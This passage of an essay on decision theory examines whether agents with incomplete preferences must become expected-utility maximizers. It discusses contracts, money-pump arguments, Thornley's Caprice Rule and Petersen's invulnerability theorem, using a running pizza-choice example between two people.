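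They combine this with their proof that a utility function can represent preferences without strong incompleteness. An agent with strongly incomplete preferences has a reason to change them, while any other agent already acts like a utility maximizer. They argue that only preferences without strong incompleteness are stable, so an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize utility. They admit that they haven't shown which completion the agent will reach when its preferences are strongly incomplete in several places. They say that if members can sign any contract, the remaining problem is bargaining, and the members would end up with a dominated result only if bargaining broke down.

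In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that the random draw can itself miss some gains. If David keeps his veto, the men still refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni, so on some evenings they don't make the full move from mushroom to pepperoni. Wentworth replied that the contract only has to show that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences could do better, and needn't be the best one available.

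But the stopping point depends on which options we list. When David keeps his veto and John loses his, the men rank anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom and below sausage, but don't rank them against each other. These preferences pass the test for a utility function. If we add a pepperoni pizza with a dollar taped to it, they fail again, because David would still refuse to give up anchovy for the new pizza (own working). The argument for stability then has to start again with the longer list.

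### How much of this is proved

Wentworth and Lorell's sketch assumes that the ranking of outcomes is fixed, and that members share the same forecast and accept or refuse swaps based on terminal value alone. Even under these assumptions, they mention the possible flaw that moving probability from A to B may also affect other options the agent could reach from A or B.

A sixth topping shows how this can happen. Suppose the restaurant adds artichoke, which David ranks between anchovy and sausage, and John between mushroom and pepperoni. Both men prefer it to mushroom and anchovy, but they disagree about whether it beats pepperoni. If they hold anchovy, they will trade it for artichoke when offered, but if they hold pepperoni, John will refuse. So each time David allows a trade from anchovy to pepperoni, he loses a chance of getting artichoke.

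With three random offers again, but now from five toppings, the contract with David's probability at 2/3 leaves the chance of ending with anchovy at 9/125. Mushroom falls from 4/125 to 1/125, artichoke falls from 29/125 to about 28.3/125, and pepperoni gains everything the other two lose. David ends up worse off if he prefers artichoke to pepperoni by more than 4.5 times as much as he prefers pepperoni to mushroom. The men can repair the contract with a third promise, that John also stops blocking swaps from pepperoni to artichoke in one ninth of the cases in which David concedes. Artichoke then returns to 29/125, and the only remaining change is a shift of 3/125 from mushroom to pepperoni (own working). Wentworth and Lorell don't prove that a long enough list of promises can always make such a repair.

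They expect the problem to shrink if members use instrumental values instead of terminal ones. This change is also necessary when offers specify both the pizza given up and the pizza received. Suppose the men hold mushroom and know that someone will offer anchovy for mushroom, then pepperoni for anchovy, and finally, with probability e, sausage for mushroom. Without a contract, they keep the mushroom until the last offer, and their prospects are worth 1 + 3e to David and 2 + 2e to John. With a contract in which both give up their vetoes, they end up with pepperoni, worth 2 to David and 3 to John. The contract harms both men if e is above 1/2 (own working). They would see this if they compared the pizzas by instrumental value, because both would then prefer mushroom to pepperoni.

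For instrumental values, Wentworth and Lorell say only that the argument "should then mostly carry over", probably with a policy in place of a fixed ranking.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) supplies part of the missing proof. Critch considers two parties who build a machine to act for both over a series of steps. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both. Critch proves that when the parties have the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes some fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities. The result already allows for later trades and their side effects because he compares whole policies.

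The proof uses a random draw much like the one in the pizza contract. We can plot each policy as a point, with David's expected utility on the horizontal axis and John's on the vertical. If the machine can choose between two policies at random before it starts, and then keep to its choice, it can reach any point on the line between them. The points it can reach therefore form a shape without dents, and at any point on the shape's upper right edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

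In the pizza example, the veto rule's point, (207, 207), lies inside the shape. The random contract's point, (210, 210), lies on the part of the edge that runs straight from (208, 214), where both men concede, to (214, 202), where only John does. No other policy would be better for both men than the random contract. The line's slope corresponds to weights of 2/3 for David and 1/3 for John, which give anchovy and pepperoni the same score (own working).

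If the members of a committee share a forecast and reach an agreement that they can't all improve on, they act as one expected-utility maximizer. Critch's theorem doesn't show that they will reach such an agreement. It also assumes that each member has a complete utility function, so it applies to a single agent with gaps in its preferences only if those gaps come from an internal committee of such members. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal treatment published two months after the essay, defends the opposite conclusion for agents that choose by a different rule that needs no contract.

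### Planning ahead, then trading without foresight

The men in the example trade as if no more offers were coming, but they sign a contract purely for the sake of later offers. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia and admit that it's odd. Their first reply is that different parties may do the planning and the trading. A designer, or a process such as evolution, could shape the preferences of an agent that will later trade without foresight. Their second is to let the members look ahead when they trade as well.

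In this example, David and John still need a contract even if they both look ahead. With foresight, they refuse any pizza but sausage in the first two offers. At each stage, David sees no gain in swapping cheese for mushroom or pepperoni, and John sees none in swapping it for anchovy, because the new pizza would make it harder to agree on later swaps. They accept whatever is offered last, and each man's prospects are worth 202/64, less than the 207/64 they get when they are myopic. A binding agreement to follow the random contract would raise this to 210/64 (own working).

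Thornley objected in the comments that an agent has no reason of its own to complete its preferences, whether or not it can foresee the available trades. If it can foresee them, it can avoid dominated results by following a suitable choice rule, even with incomplete preferences. If it can't, it won't know what it has missed. He compared an agent in the second case to someone who doesn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won. The ticket would have made them richer, but nothing they knew gave them a reason to buy it.

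In the remaining case, where the designer is far-sighted and the agent is short-sighted, Thornley accepted that the designer could improve the agent's results by completing its preferences, and called this a good result in its own right. But this claim is weaker than the conclusion people usually draw from these arguments, that a capable agent will make itself into a utility maximizer. A designer who wants an agent with gaps in its preferences, for example because gaps might make it easier to switch off, can leave them in.

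As discussed earlier, Wentworth replied that the agent may not know which trades are coming. The agent can still treat each choice as a lottery over later offers, but a lottery over offers that the men will veto isn't worth much to either of them. Wentworth's reply therefore has some force for a committee that keeps its veto rule, but Thornley proposes that the agent replace the rule.

### Two equally likely evenings

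Thornley argued that completing an agent's preferences may not reduce its chance of a dominated result, even for a far-sighted designer. In a pizza version of his example, the men must first choose between mushroom and anchovy. On half of all evenings, someone then offers them a mushroom pizza and a dollar in exchange for anchovy, and on the other half, someone offers an anchovy pizza and a dollar in exchange for mushroom. The men can't tell in advance which offer they will get.

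Suppose they choose mushroom with probability p. Their chance of ending up with plain mushroom on an evening when they could have had mushroom and a dollar is then 0.5 × p, and their chance of making the corresponding mistake with anchovy is 0.5 × (1 − p). These add up to 0.5 whatever p is. The designer can complete the men's preferences by ranking mushroom above anchovy, or the other way round, but this changes only p, so the chance of a dominated result stays at 0.5.

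Thornley concluded that the argument for completion works only if the designer thinks some series of offers are more likely than others. Even then, if 60% of evenings were of the first kind, always choosing anchovy would cut the chance of a dominated result only to 0.4. The men would also never choose mushroom first, and David and John disagree about whether that is an improvement.

The calculation is correct, but it leaves out what the men do with the later offer. Under the veto rule, they turn it down on both kinds of evening, since one of them always prefers the topping they have. If they toss a coin for the first choice, they get a plain mushroom pizza half the time and a plain anchovy pizza the other half. If they still toss the coin but agree to accept the later offer whenever it comes, each topping is as likely as before, but half the time their pizza comes with a dollar. Both men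 gain, although the chance of a dominated result is still 0.5 (own working).

This agreement completes their preferences by ranking the two plain pizzas equally and ranking the two pizzas with a dollar equally above them. So a completion can help even when it doesn't make dominated results less likely. But if the men already accept the later offers, the contract adds nothing, and Thornley's point still holds.

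### Offers that never come

The contract works only if both concessions have some chance of taking effect. Suppose the men start with cheese and get just one offer. Neither man would have vetoed it, so the contract changes nothing. If nobody ever offers anchovy to people who hold mushroom, John has nothing to concede in return, and David would only be agreeing to swap anchovy for pepperoni, which he doesn't want to do (own working).

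Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged this gap in the comments. For such cases, Wentworth suggested the weaker claim that the agent can complete its preferences by adding a preference about a trade that will never happen, and that it will be indifferent between doing so and leaving its preferences alone.

Some trades are physically impossible. One commenter imagined outcomes in which John is free, imprisoned or dead and David is alive or dead. Even if David were dead, the two men would prefer John to be free rather than in prison. But they have no joint preference between either of those outcomes and one in which John is dead and David is alive. This is strong incompleteness, with the same structure as the pizza example. To benefit from a contract, they would have to pass through the outcome in which David is alive and John is dead, so David would have to come back to life, and then John. Another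 commenter replied that people can often trade before the irreversible event, when the options are still "John will die tomorrow" and "David will die tomorrow". This helps only if they see the danger in time and can make a binding agreement about it.

Some vetoes also protect something that the members value only once they have it. Before having children, a couple may have no preference between the children they might have. Afterwards, they would refuse to exchange their child for another, and they wouldn't have wanted to sign away the right to refuse in advance. Treating "having this child" and "having this child after giving up another" as the same outcome is too coarse here. A contract that keeps the chance of each coarsely described outcome fixed, as the pizza contract does with anchovy, could make the couple worse off.

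### When the members disagree about the future

The pizza contract assumes that David and John expect the same offers. Suppose they will get a single offer tonight. Either they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. In the first case, John loses 1 and David gains 2 if John concedes. In the second, David loses 1 and John gains 2 if David concedes. If they both think the two cases are equally likely, each expects to gain 0.5 from an agreement to give up their vetoes.

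But suppose each man is 90% sure that he will be the one who has to concede. Each then expects to lose 0.7. Randomizing doesn't help, because David will sign only if his probability of conceding is less than 2/9 of John's, and John only if his is less than 2/9 of David's. These conditions can't both be true (own working).

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make the contract acceptable to both men, and here insurance does. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility to each man, they can agree that whoever benefits from a concession pays the other $1.50. The man who concedes loses 1 unit and receives 1.5, while the other gains 2 and pays 1.5, so each comes out 0.5 ahead whichever offer arrives. They can therefore both sign without agreeing on who is right (own working).

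Critch's theorem covers disagreement in general. When the parties have different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. After each observation, it must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened, so a party that predicted better gains weight relative to the others.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. If it always splits the cake, each expects only 20. A robot that kept fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities after looking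 at the cake couldn't follow the colour-based policy. With roughly equal weights it would always split the cake, and with very unequal weights it would always favour the same person.

The same rule also works for the earlier bet that caused a problem for a weighted sum. Under that bet, the men get anchovy if a vegetarian comes (80% likely according to David, 20% according to John) and mushroom if not. Suppose they start with equal weights. If a vegetarian comes, David's weight rises to 0.8, and anchovy scores 2.6 to mushroom's 1.2. If none comes, John's weight rises to 0.8, and mushroom scores 1.8 to anchovy's 1.4. The policy therefore carries out the bet (own working).

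Such a policy maximizes a single expected utility, but that utility depends on whose picture of the world is true, David's or John's, as well as on the dinners. Critch shows that the policy matches the behaviour of an agent that is unsure whose picture is true, and wants what David wants if David's is true and what John wants if John's is. Someone who watched the men's dinners and expected a fixed ranking of toppings would see the ranking change with the news.

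The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still doesn't want to change its own. Critch notes that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't. Alice would then want to learn from him, and might give up some influence over the machine in exchange for the information.

### When bargaining fails

The members may fail to agree even if they share a forecast. In the pizza example, suppose John always concedes and the men have to settle only the probability that David does. John gains if that probability is above 5/12, and David gains at any probability. David would like it to be just above 5/12, which gives him about 211.5/64 and leaves John barely better off. John would like it to be 1, which gives him 214/64 and David 208/64 (own working). Each man could hold out for better terms, and David could claim to love anchovy more than he does.

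Economists have studied the losses such bluffing causes. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider a seller with one object and a potential buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not to the other. The two ranges of possible values overlap, every value in each range is possible, and both people are risk-neutral. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that, without an outside subsidy, no bargaining procedure can make the sale happen exactly when the buyer values the object more. Any unsubsidized procedure that did so would require one of them to take part at an expected loss or would reward them for lying.

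Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best the two can do is trade only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. They can achieve this with a simple procedure in which each names a price and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they miss a sale that would have benefited both. On average they lose about 16% of the possible gains (own working). A subsidy large enough to make every worthwhile sale happen would cost 1/6, as much as the total gains from those sales.

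A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay cited this theorem as a reason to doubt that members will always complete their preferences. The theorem applies less directly here because it holds only when it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both sides, and the random contract removes that uncertainty. The contract keeps the chance of anchovy fixed, so it guarantees a gain to anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom, however much they like anchovy. If the men know each other's rankings and share a forecast, David can't credibly say that the contract would hurt him. He can still hold out for a larger share of the gain, but they could agree to use the probability that keeps anchovy fixed as a neutral default. The theorem is a more serious obstacle where the members don't know each other's rankings, or where every contract on offer makes someone give up something whose value only they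 know.

Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the theorem also depends on how people value money. The original model assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to someone however much they already have. If people are averse enough to risk, or if what they will pay depends strongly enough on their wealth, a buyer and a seller can trade efficiently even though neither knows how much the object is worth to the other. Their procedure also uses chance. When the two values are nearly equal, it decides at random who gets the object, with probabilities that depend on what each person reports.

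Repetition can also reduce the losses, without payments. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, study groups that face many independent copies of the same decision. Their procedure limits how often each member can make each claim about their preferences. If David cares unusually strongly about anchovy on one evening in ten, he may say so on only ten evenings out of a hundred, so he does best to save the claim for evenings when it is true. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the losses from private information become negligible as the number of decisions grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that one bound in the definition of approximate honesty was too strict, and that the theorem holds once the bound is loosened. The theorem supports Wentworth and Lorell for committees that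 repeatedly decide the same kind of question, but it doesn't help two people who share a pizza once.

Negotiation can also take more effort than it is worth. The random contract gives each man 3/64 of a unit of utility, the same as raising his chance of sausage instead of cheese by about 1.2 percentage points (own working). If it takes half an hour to work out the probabilities and find a trustworthy way to make the draw, the men may reasonably prefer to keep their vetoes. Another commenter noted that members may also have preferences about the process, such as a dislike of settling things by lot.

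### What this implies for markets

Wentworth became interested in the question through financial markets. Traders already exploit most opportunities for easy profit, which suggests that a market might act as if it had a utility function. In 2019, he argued that it needn't, but the argument from contracts leads to the opposite conclusion. If traders can gain by signing contracts that complete the market's preferences, competent traders will sign them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore gave their essay an alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences".

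A market has a representative agent if a single utility maximizer could stand in for all its traders. According to Wentworth and Lorell, most economists deny that real markets have one. They reply that if no such agent exists, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts and charging a share of the gains. Wentworth and Lorell expect the hard part to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people.

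This assumes that the gains are larger than the cost of collecting them. A broker who arranged David and John's contract would have to take the fee out of their gains of 3/64 each. If the traders also have private information, the broker has to leave them enough to make honesty worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite show this in calculating the most a broker can earn from a buyer and a seller. A market could therefore lack a representative agent even though nobody is overlooking an easy profit.

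It is also unclear how far economists have proved that markets lack a utility function. A commenter who had searched the literature with a colleague reported finding no general proof, only one that rules out functions of a particular restricted form. The commenter thought economists usually use "representative agent" more narrowly, to mean a typical household whose behaviour resembles that of the whole economy. A market could have complete preferences without resembling any of its traders.

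## Avoiding losses while keeping the gaps

A contract is one way for David and John to stop passing up gains. They could also keep their gaps and replace the veto rule with another rule for choosing. Whether this works depends on what losses gaps can cause, and on whether an agent can avoid those losses without acting against its preferences.

### Two ways to lose

Suppose the men hold pepperoni. Someone offers them anchovy for it and, if they accept, offers them mushroom for the anchovy. They have no preference at either step, so they might accept both offers. They would then have mushroom, though both prefer the pepperoni they started with. Philosophers call this a single-souring money pump, in which an agent trades A for B and then B for a worse version of A.

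In the single-sweetening pump, the agent refuses to trade A for B and so misses a later chance to trade B for a better version of A. Suppose the men hold mushroom. Someone offers to swap it for anchovy and, if they accept, offers to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If they refuse the first swap, they keep the mushroom and are never offered pepperoni.

If the men tossed a coin whenever they had no preference, they would end up with mushroom a quarter of the time in the souring pump and half the time in the sweetening pump (own working). Thornley notes in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent that trades only for something it prefers, as the men do under the veto rule, is safe from souring but always loses to sweetening. Looking ahead doesn't help with sweetening. John has no reason to allow the swap to anchovy, because he knows that David would veto the next swap, from anchovy to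 pepperoni.

### From a possible loss to a forced one

Neither pump forces an agent with gaps to lose. In the souring pump, the men can keep the pepperoni, or take the anchovy and stop there. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson points out that this makes the pump a poor swindle, because the swindler may only swap one pizza for another. He then argues that agents with gaps ought to take precautions, and that those precautions expose them to a pump they can't escape.

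Gustafsson's argument for precaution starts with men who have swapped pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom. The two swaps together were irrational, because the men knowingly ended up with something worse than they started with, so at least one of the swaps must have been irrational. It must have been the swap to anchovy, because by the time of the swap to mushroom, the pepperoni was gone and the men had no preference between the two pizzas left. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what someone actually does later, so the men should refuse the anchovy even if they would have stopped there.

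This precaution protects the men from the souring pump. But suppose they hold pepperoni and someone makes them four offers, one at a time. They know all the offers in advance, neither cares much about a dollar or two, and the offers stop as soon as they accept one.

1. Keep the pepperoni and pay $1.
2. Keep the pepperoni and pay $2.
3. Swap the pepperoni for anchovy.
4. Swap the pepperoni for anchovy and pay $1.

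If they refuse all four offers, they keep the pepperoni and pay nothing. To see what they will do, we can work back from the last offer, where they have no preference and might accept or refuse. At the third offer, refusing could leave them with anchovy and a dollar less, which is worse than anchovy, and it can't lead to anything they prefer to anchovy, so they accept as a precaution. The second offer is therefore a choice between pepperoni for $2 and anchovy, and again they might accept or refuse. At the first offer, refusing could lead them to pay $2 for the pepperoni instead of $1, and it can't lead to anything they prefer to pepperoni for $1. So they accept, and pay a dollar for a pizza they already had. This is Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump with pizzas in place of his letters. He can make the payment ruinous by adding earlier rounds with higher fees.

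The argument needs several assumptions, and the table gives the main ones.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unexploitability | An agent should never knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free. |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | Making both swaps in a souring pump is irrational when the agent knows the offers in advance. |
| Rational Decomposition | If a sequence of choices is irrational, so is at least one choice in it, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are at fault. |
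| Decision-Tree Separability | Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. |
| Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent in fact does later. |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least while it has chosen rationally so far. |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives some worsening of one option, it survives some worsening of the other. |
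| Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to be irrational in any possible situation. |

The four offers must also be possible, but they needn't be likely. Gustafsson asks whether preferences with gaps are rational, and he denies that an agent can be rational just because it is lucky enough never to meet a trader who makes those offers. He thinks a rational agent needs only a method that would rank any two options when it compared them. It doesn't need to store a ranking of every pair, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum.

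### The Caprice Rule

Thornley rejects the assumption that only the remaining options matter. He suggests that an agent should never choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. Men who had given up pepperoni for anchovy would then refuse mushroom, so taking the anchovy would be safe.

This policy depends only on the past, so it doesn't prevent the loss in the sweetening pump, which comes from refusing the first offer. In a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's essay, Thornley proposed a more general rule that covers both pumps. He named it the Caprice Rule, after the philosopher Brian Weatherson's rule for agents with several probability functions. The agent compares the results of all the sequences of trades open to it. It excludes any sequence if another has a result at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one. It then picks freely from the rest.

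The table applies the rule to the two pumps (own working).

| Pump | Sequence of choices | Final pizza | Worth to David | Worth to John | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | Keep pepperoni | pepperoni | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Souring | Take anchovy, then stop | anchovy | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Souring | Take anchovy, then mushroom | mushroom | 1 | 2 | no |
| Sweetening | Keep mushroom | mushroom | 1 | 2 | no |
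| Sweetening | Take anchovy, then stop | anchovy | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Sweetening | Take anchovy, then pepperoni | pepperoni | 2 | 3 | yes |

In both pumps, the rule excludes mushroom because pepperoni is available and both men prefer it. In the sweetening pump, the men must therefore accept the anchovy, though they needn't then accept the pepperoni.

The Caprice Rule also prevents the loss in the four-offer pump. It excludes the three offers that include a fee, because the same pizza is available for free. The men can refuse every offer and keep the pepperoni, or take the anchovy at the third offer. If they refuse the anchovy, they know they won't later accept it with a fee, so they no longer need the precaution that led them to pay (own working).

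Thornley concludes that a contract can't move probability from mushroom to pepperoni in such cases, because an agent that follows the Caprice Rule never ends up with mushroom. That is right for a single agent, but with two people it matters how they choose among the sequences the rule allows. In the sweetening pump, the veto rule leaves John with mushroom, worth 2 to him, while the Caprice Rule could leave him with anchovy, worth only 1. If a coin decides between anchovy and pepperoni, John expects 2, the same as under the veto rule, and David expects 2.5 instead of 1. With any smaller chance of pepperoni, John would rather keep his veto (own working). So the Caprice Rule protects the preferences that the two men share, but they still have to agree on how to choose among the sequences it allows.

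### Why the plan only breaks ties

The Caprice Rule requires an agent to carry out a sequence it has picked, or at least not to switch to one it has excluded. Philosophers use the term "resolute choice" for making a plan and sticking to it. Resolute choice sometimes requires people to act against what they want at the time, but an agent with gaps can stick to its plan without doing so.

Suppose the men turned down pepperoni for anchovy and now refuse mushroom because they like it less than pepperoni. They have no preference between anchovy and mushroom, so refusing doesn't go against their preferences. More generally, if an agent's preferences are transitive, the policy never forbids an option while allowing a worse one, because anything worse than a forbidden option is also worse than what the agent turned down. The policy also never forbids every option if the agent knows what it will be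 offered and can predict its own choices, because such an agent turns an option down only when it can still get something that isn't worse.

An agent with cyclic preferences, by contrast, can end up paying to keep what she already has. Suppose the professor from the earlier example prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. In Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, retold with the dean, she holds A, and the dean first offers to let her keep it for a small fee. If she refuses, he offers B, and if she refuses that, he offers C. At the last offer, she would choose C over A. Knowing this, she would take B at the second offer, because she prefers B to C. Refusing the first offer would therefore get her B, and she prefers A with the fee to B, so she pays.

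She can avoid the fee by sticking to a plan, but every such plan requires her to act against a preference. To keep A for free, she must refuse C at the end. To end up with C, she must refuse B. To end up with B, she must refuse A with a fee (own working). David and John can plan ahead without acting against a preference.

Gustafsson would object that it is still unclear why the men should care about the pepperoni once it is gone. He calls it a sunk cost and holds that only their preferences between the remaining options should guide them. But those preferences don't settle the choice between anchovy and mushroom, so something else has to. If the men may toss a coin, it is hard to see why they may not use their memory of the pepperoni, since doing so does them no harm and prevents a loss.

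The objection is weaker still when used to support a prediction about how agents will behave. Gustafsson concludes that rational agents must have complete preferences, whereas many writers on AI safety claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have them. Thornley points out that, to support this second claim, the argument must assume that such agents will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. We have little reason to expect this of an agent that can remember those options and does better by remembering them.

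### Which theorems rule out gaps

Thornley's essay addresses a broader claim. Writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them proves this.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximizes expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Their theorem isn't about dominated strategies, and completeness is one of its premises. Leonard Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem are of the same kind. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it shows that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximizes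 expected utility for some suitable probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

That leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions an opponent can reject. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so if his argument for completeness fails, the others don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

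Some readers objected to the essay's title. One argued that the theorems are plainly about coherence, and that few of the writers Thornley quoted believed every advanced AI must maximize expected utility. Thornley replied that he was denying a weaker claim, that any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer will follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Another reader wanted the term "coherence theorem" to cover any proof that an agent following certain principles has a certain property. Thornley accepted that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result would then qualify. The dispute about the name doesn't affect his main point, since none of the theorems he lists shows that an agent with gaps must sometimes lose because of them.

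### When the offers are uncertain

Wentworth's main reply to the Caprice Rule was that agents rarely know which trades are coming. He also distrusted small decision trees because they implicitly assign most trades a probability of zero. In the souring pump, for example, nobody ever offers the men their pepperoni back. He expected such cases to matter much less in a larger world with many more trades. He added that in all of Thornley's examples, the agent never preferred keeping its gaps to filling them, and was at best indifferent.

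Thornley answered that the agent needs only a forecast to follow the rule, because it can treat its present choice as a choice between lotteries. It takes the lottery it prefers, and if it has no preference, neither choice is dominated. The same method works for trees with more offers and chance events.

We can apply the Caprice Rule to the sweetening pump. Suppose the men hold mushroom and someone offers them anchovy. If they accept, there is a chance q that someone will later offer pepperoni for the anchovy, and they plan to take it. This plan is worth 3 − q to David and 1 + 2q to John, while keeping mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John. David always gains from the plan, but John does at least as well only if q is at least one half. So the rule excludes keeping mushroom when q is at least one half, and otherwise allows it (own working).

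If q is 0.4 and they keep the mushroom, on four evenings in ten they miss a pepperoni pizza that both would have preferred. Thornley and another commenter disagreed mainly about whether this counts as a dominated strategy.

### Comparing lotteries state by state

The commenter compared strategies by their outcomes in each state, meaning each way that chance could turn out. If someone would have offered pepperoni, the men do better with the plan than with mushroom. If nobody would have, they get anchovy, and they have no preference between anchovy and mushroom. The plan is sometimes better and never worse, so on this view it dominates keeping the mushroom, however small q is.

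Thornley replied with an example about careers. An agent cares about love and money. Career A scores 0 for love and 10 for money, career A+ scores 0 and 11, and career B scores 10 and 0. The agent accepts any weight on love between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest on money, and prefers one career to another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. It prefers A+ to A, but it can't rank either against B.

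Now suppose the agent must choose between A and a lottery with a 10% chance of A+ and a 90% chance of B. The lottery scores 9 for love and 1.1 for money (Thornley's comment misprints the second figure as 0.11). With a weight of 0.6 on love, the lottery beats A by 5.84 to 4. With a weight of 0.4, it loses by 4.26 to 6, because the small chance of a slightly better A doesn't make up for the large chance of B. So the agent has no preference between them, although the lottery sometimes gives A+ and never gives anything worse than A.

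Thornley therefore distinguishes two relations between lotteries. One lottery statewise dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. He thinks advanced agents will plausibly prefer the dominating lottery. A less demanding relation, which he calls statewise pseudodominance, also allows the outcomes to be unranked in some states, as long as the first lottery's outcome is better in at least one. Thornley rejects pseudodominance as a guide to choice. If q were 1%, it would require the men to give up mushroom for a plan worth 2.99 to David but only 1.02 to John, who would end up with his second-worst pizza 99 times in 100 (own working).

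Pseudodominance can also form cycles. Thornley described a cycle of four lotteries, and the table gives a pizza version in which one coin toss determines all the results (own working).

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | anchovy | anchovy |
| 2 | anchovy, less $1 | pepperoni, plus $1 |
| 3 | pepperoni | pepperoni |
| 4 | pepperoni, less $1 | anchovy, plus $1 |

Option 1 pseudodominates option 2, because the men save a dollar on heads and can't rank the results on tails. Option 2 pseudodominates option 3, because they gain a dollar on tails and can't rank the results on heads. Likewise, option 3 pseudodominates option 4, and option 4 pseudodominates option 1. If the men always preferred an option that pseudodominated the one they held, someone could charge them ten cents for each exchange and bring them back to option 1 with 40 cents less (own working). This version uses the same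 coin throughout, so it doesn't depend on changing the state of nature between comparisons, as the commenter suspected Thornley's cycle did.

The commenter had other reasons for wanting agents to follow pseudodominance. One was that someone who ends up with A after missing A+ would regret it, even if they couldn't rank A against B. Another was that dominance should depend only on final outcomes, since an agent with arbitrary preferences about the steps in between could justify doing anything. But Thornley's agent can't choose its preferences arbitrarily, because its utility functions determine its preferences between lotteries, which depend only on the outcomes and their probabilities. The commenter later accepted that the Caprice Rule makes an agent immune to money pumps and leaves it no reason to change its own preferences, but did not accept that such an agent would behave differently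 from one with complete preferences.

A principle can also require too little of an agent with gaps. Suppose a coin toss has put anchovy in one closed box and pepperoni in the other, and someone tapes a dollar to the left box. Philosophers call this an opaque sweetening case. According to a principle called Statewise Maximality, the men needn't prefer the left box, because however the coin landed, they wouldn't prefer its topping and the dollar to the topping in the right box. According to Stochastic Dominance, they must prefer the left box, because it gives them the same chance of each topping, and the dollar makes either one better.

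Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend Stochastic Dominance. They reject two standard arguments for Statewise Maximality, one based on what a fully informed agent would prefer and the other on the idea that final outcomes take priority. The Caprice Rule is consistent with their view here, since it excludes the right box because the left one has a higher expected utility for both David and John (own working).

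*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) presents a harder case for expected utility. Negative Dominance requires that an agent who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that this requirement conflicts with independence when preferences have gaps over a rich enough set of outcomes, and it recommends giving up independence.

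The olive pizza from the earlier example shows the conflict. Both men prefer a coin toss between anchovy and pepperoni to the olive pizza. Yet they can't rank olive against either topping, so however the coin lands, they won't prefer what they get to the olive pizza they gave up (own working). An agent that applies the Caprice Rule to expected utilities has to accept this oddity, but it doesn't lose by doing so, because neither result of the toss is worse than olive. Anyone who finds the oddity unacceptable needs a different way to compare lotteries, and then has to show again that an agent using it avoids losses.

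### Petersen's theorem

The examples so far show that particular pumps fail against particular rules. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) proves a general result. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if its preferences never even allow it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. An invulnerable agent is both, though every opportunistic agent is also unexploitable, since an agent can't be forced into something its preferences don't allow. The veto rule makes David and John unexploitable in the two pumps, but the sweetening pump shows that they aren't opportunistic.

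Petersen assumes that preferences are Suzumura consistent, but not that they are transitive. Suzumura consistency means that if a chain of options, each at least as good as the next, leads back to its start, no step in it is a strict preference. Preferences have a complete and transitive extension exactly when they meet this condition. Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires no more than this, and proposes a choice rule called Strong Maximality. The agent removes every option that is worse than another, then removes any option it finds exactly as good as one already removed, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose an agent prefers sausage to pepperoni and is indifferent between pepperoni and ham, but can't rank ham against sausage. Strong Maximality removes pepperoni because it is worse than sausage, then removes ham because it is exactly as good as pepperoni, whereas a rule that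 removed only worse options would allow ham (own working).

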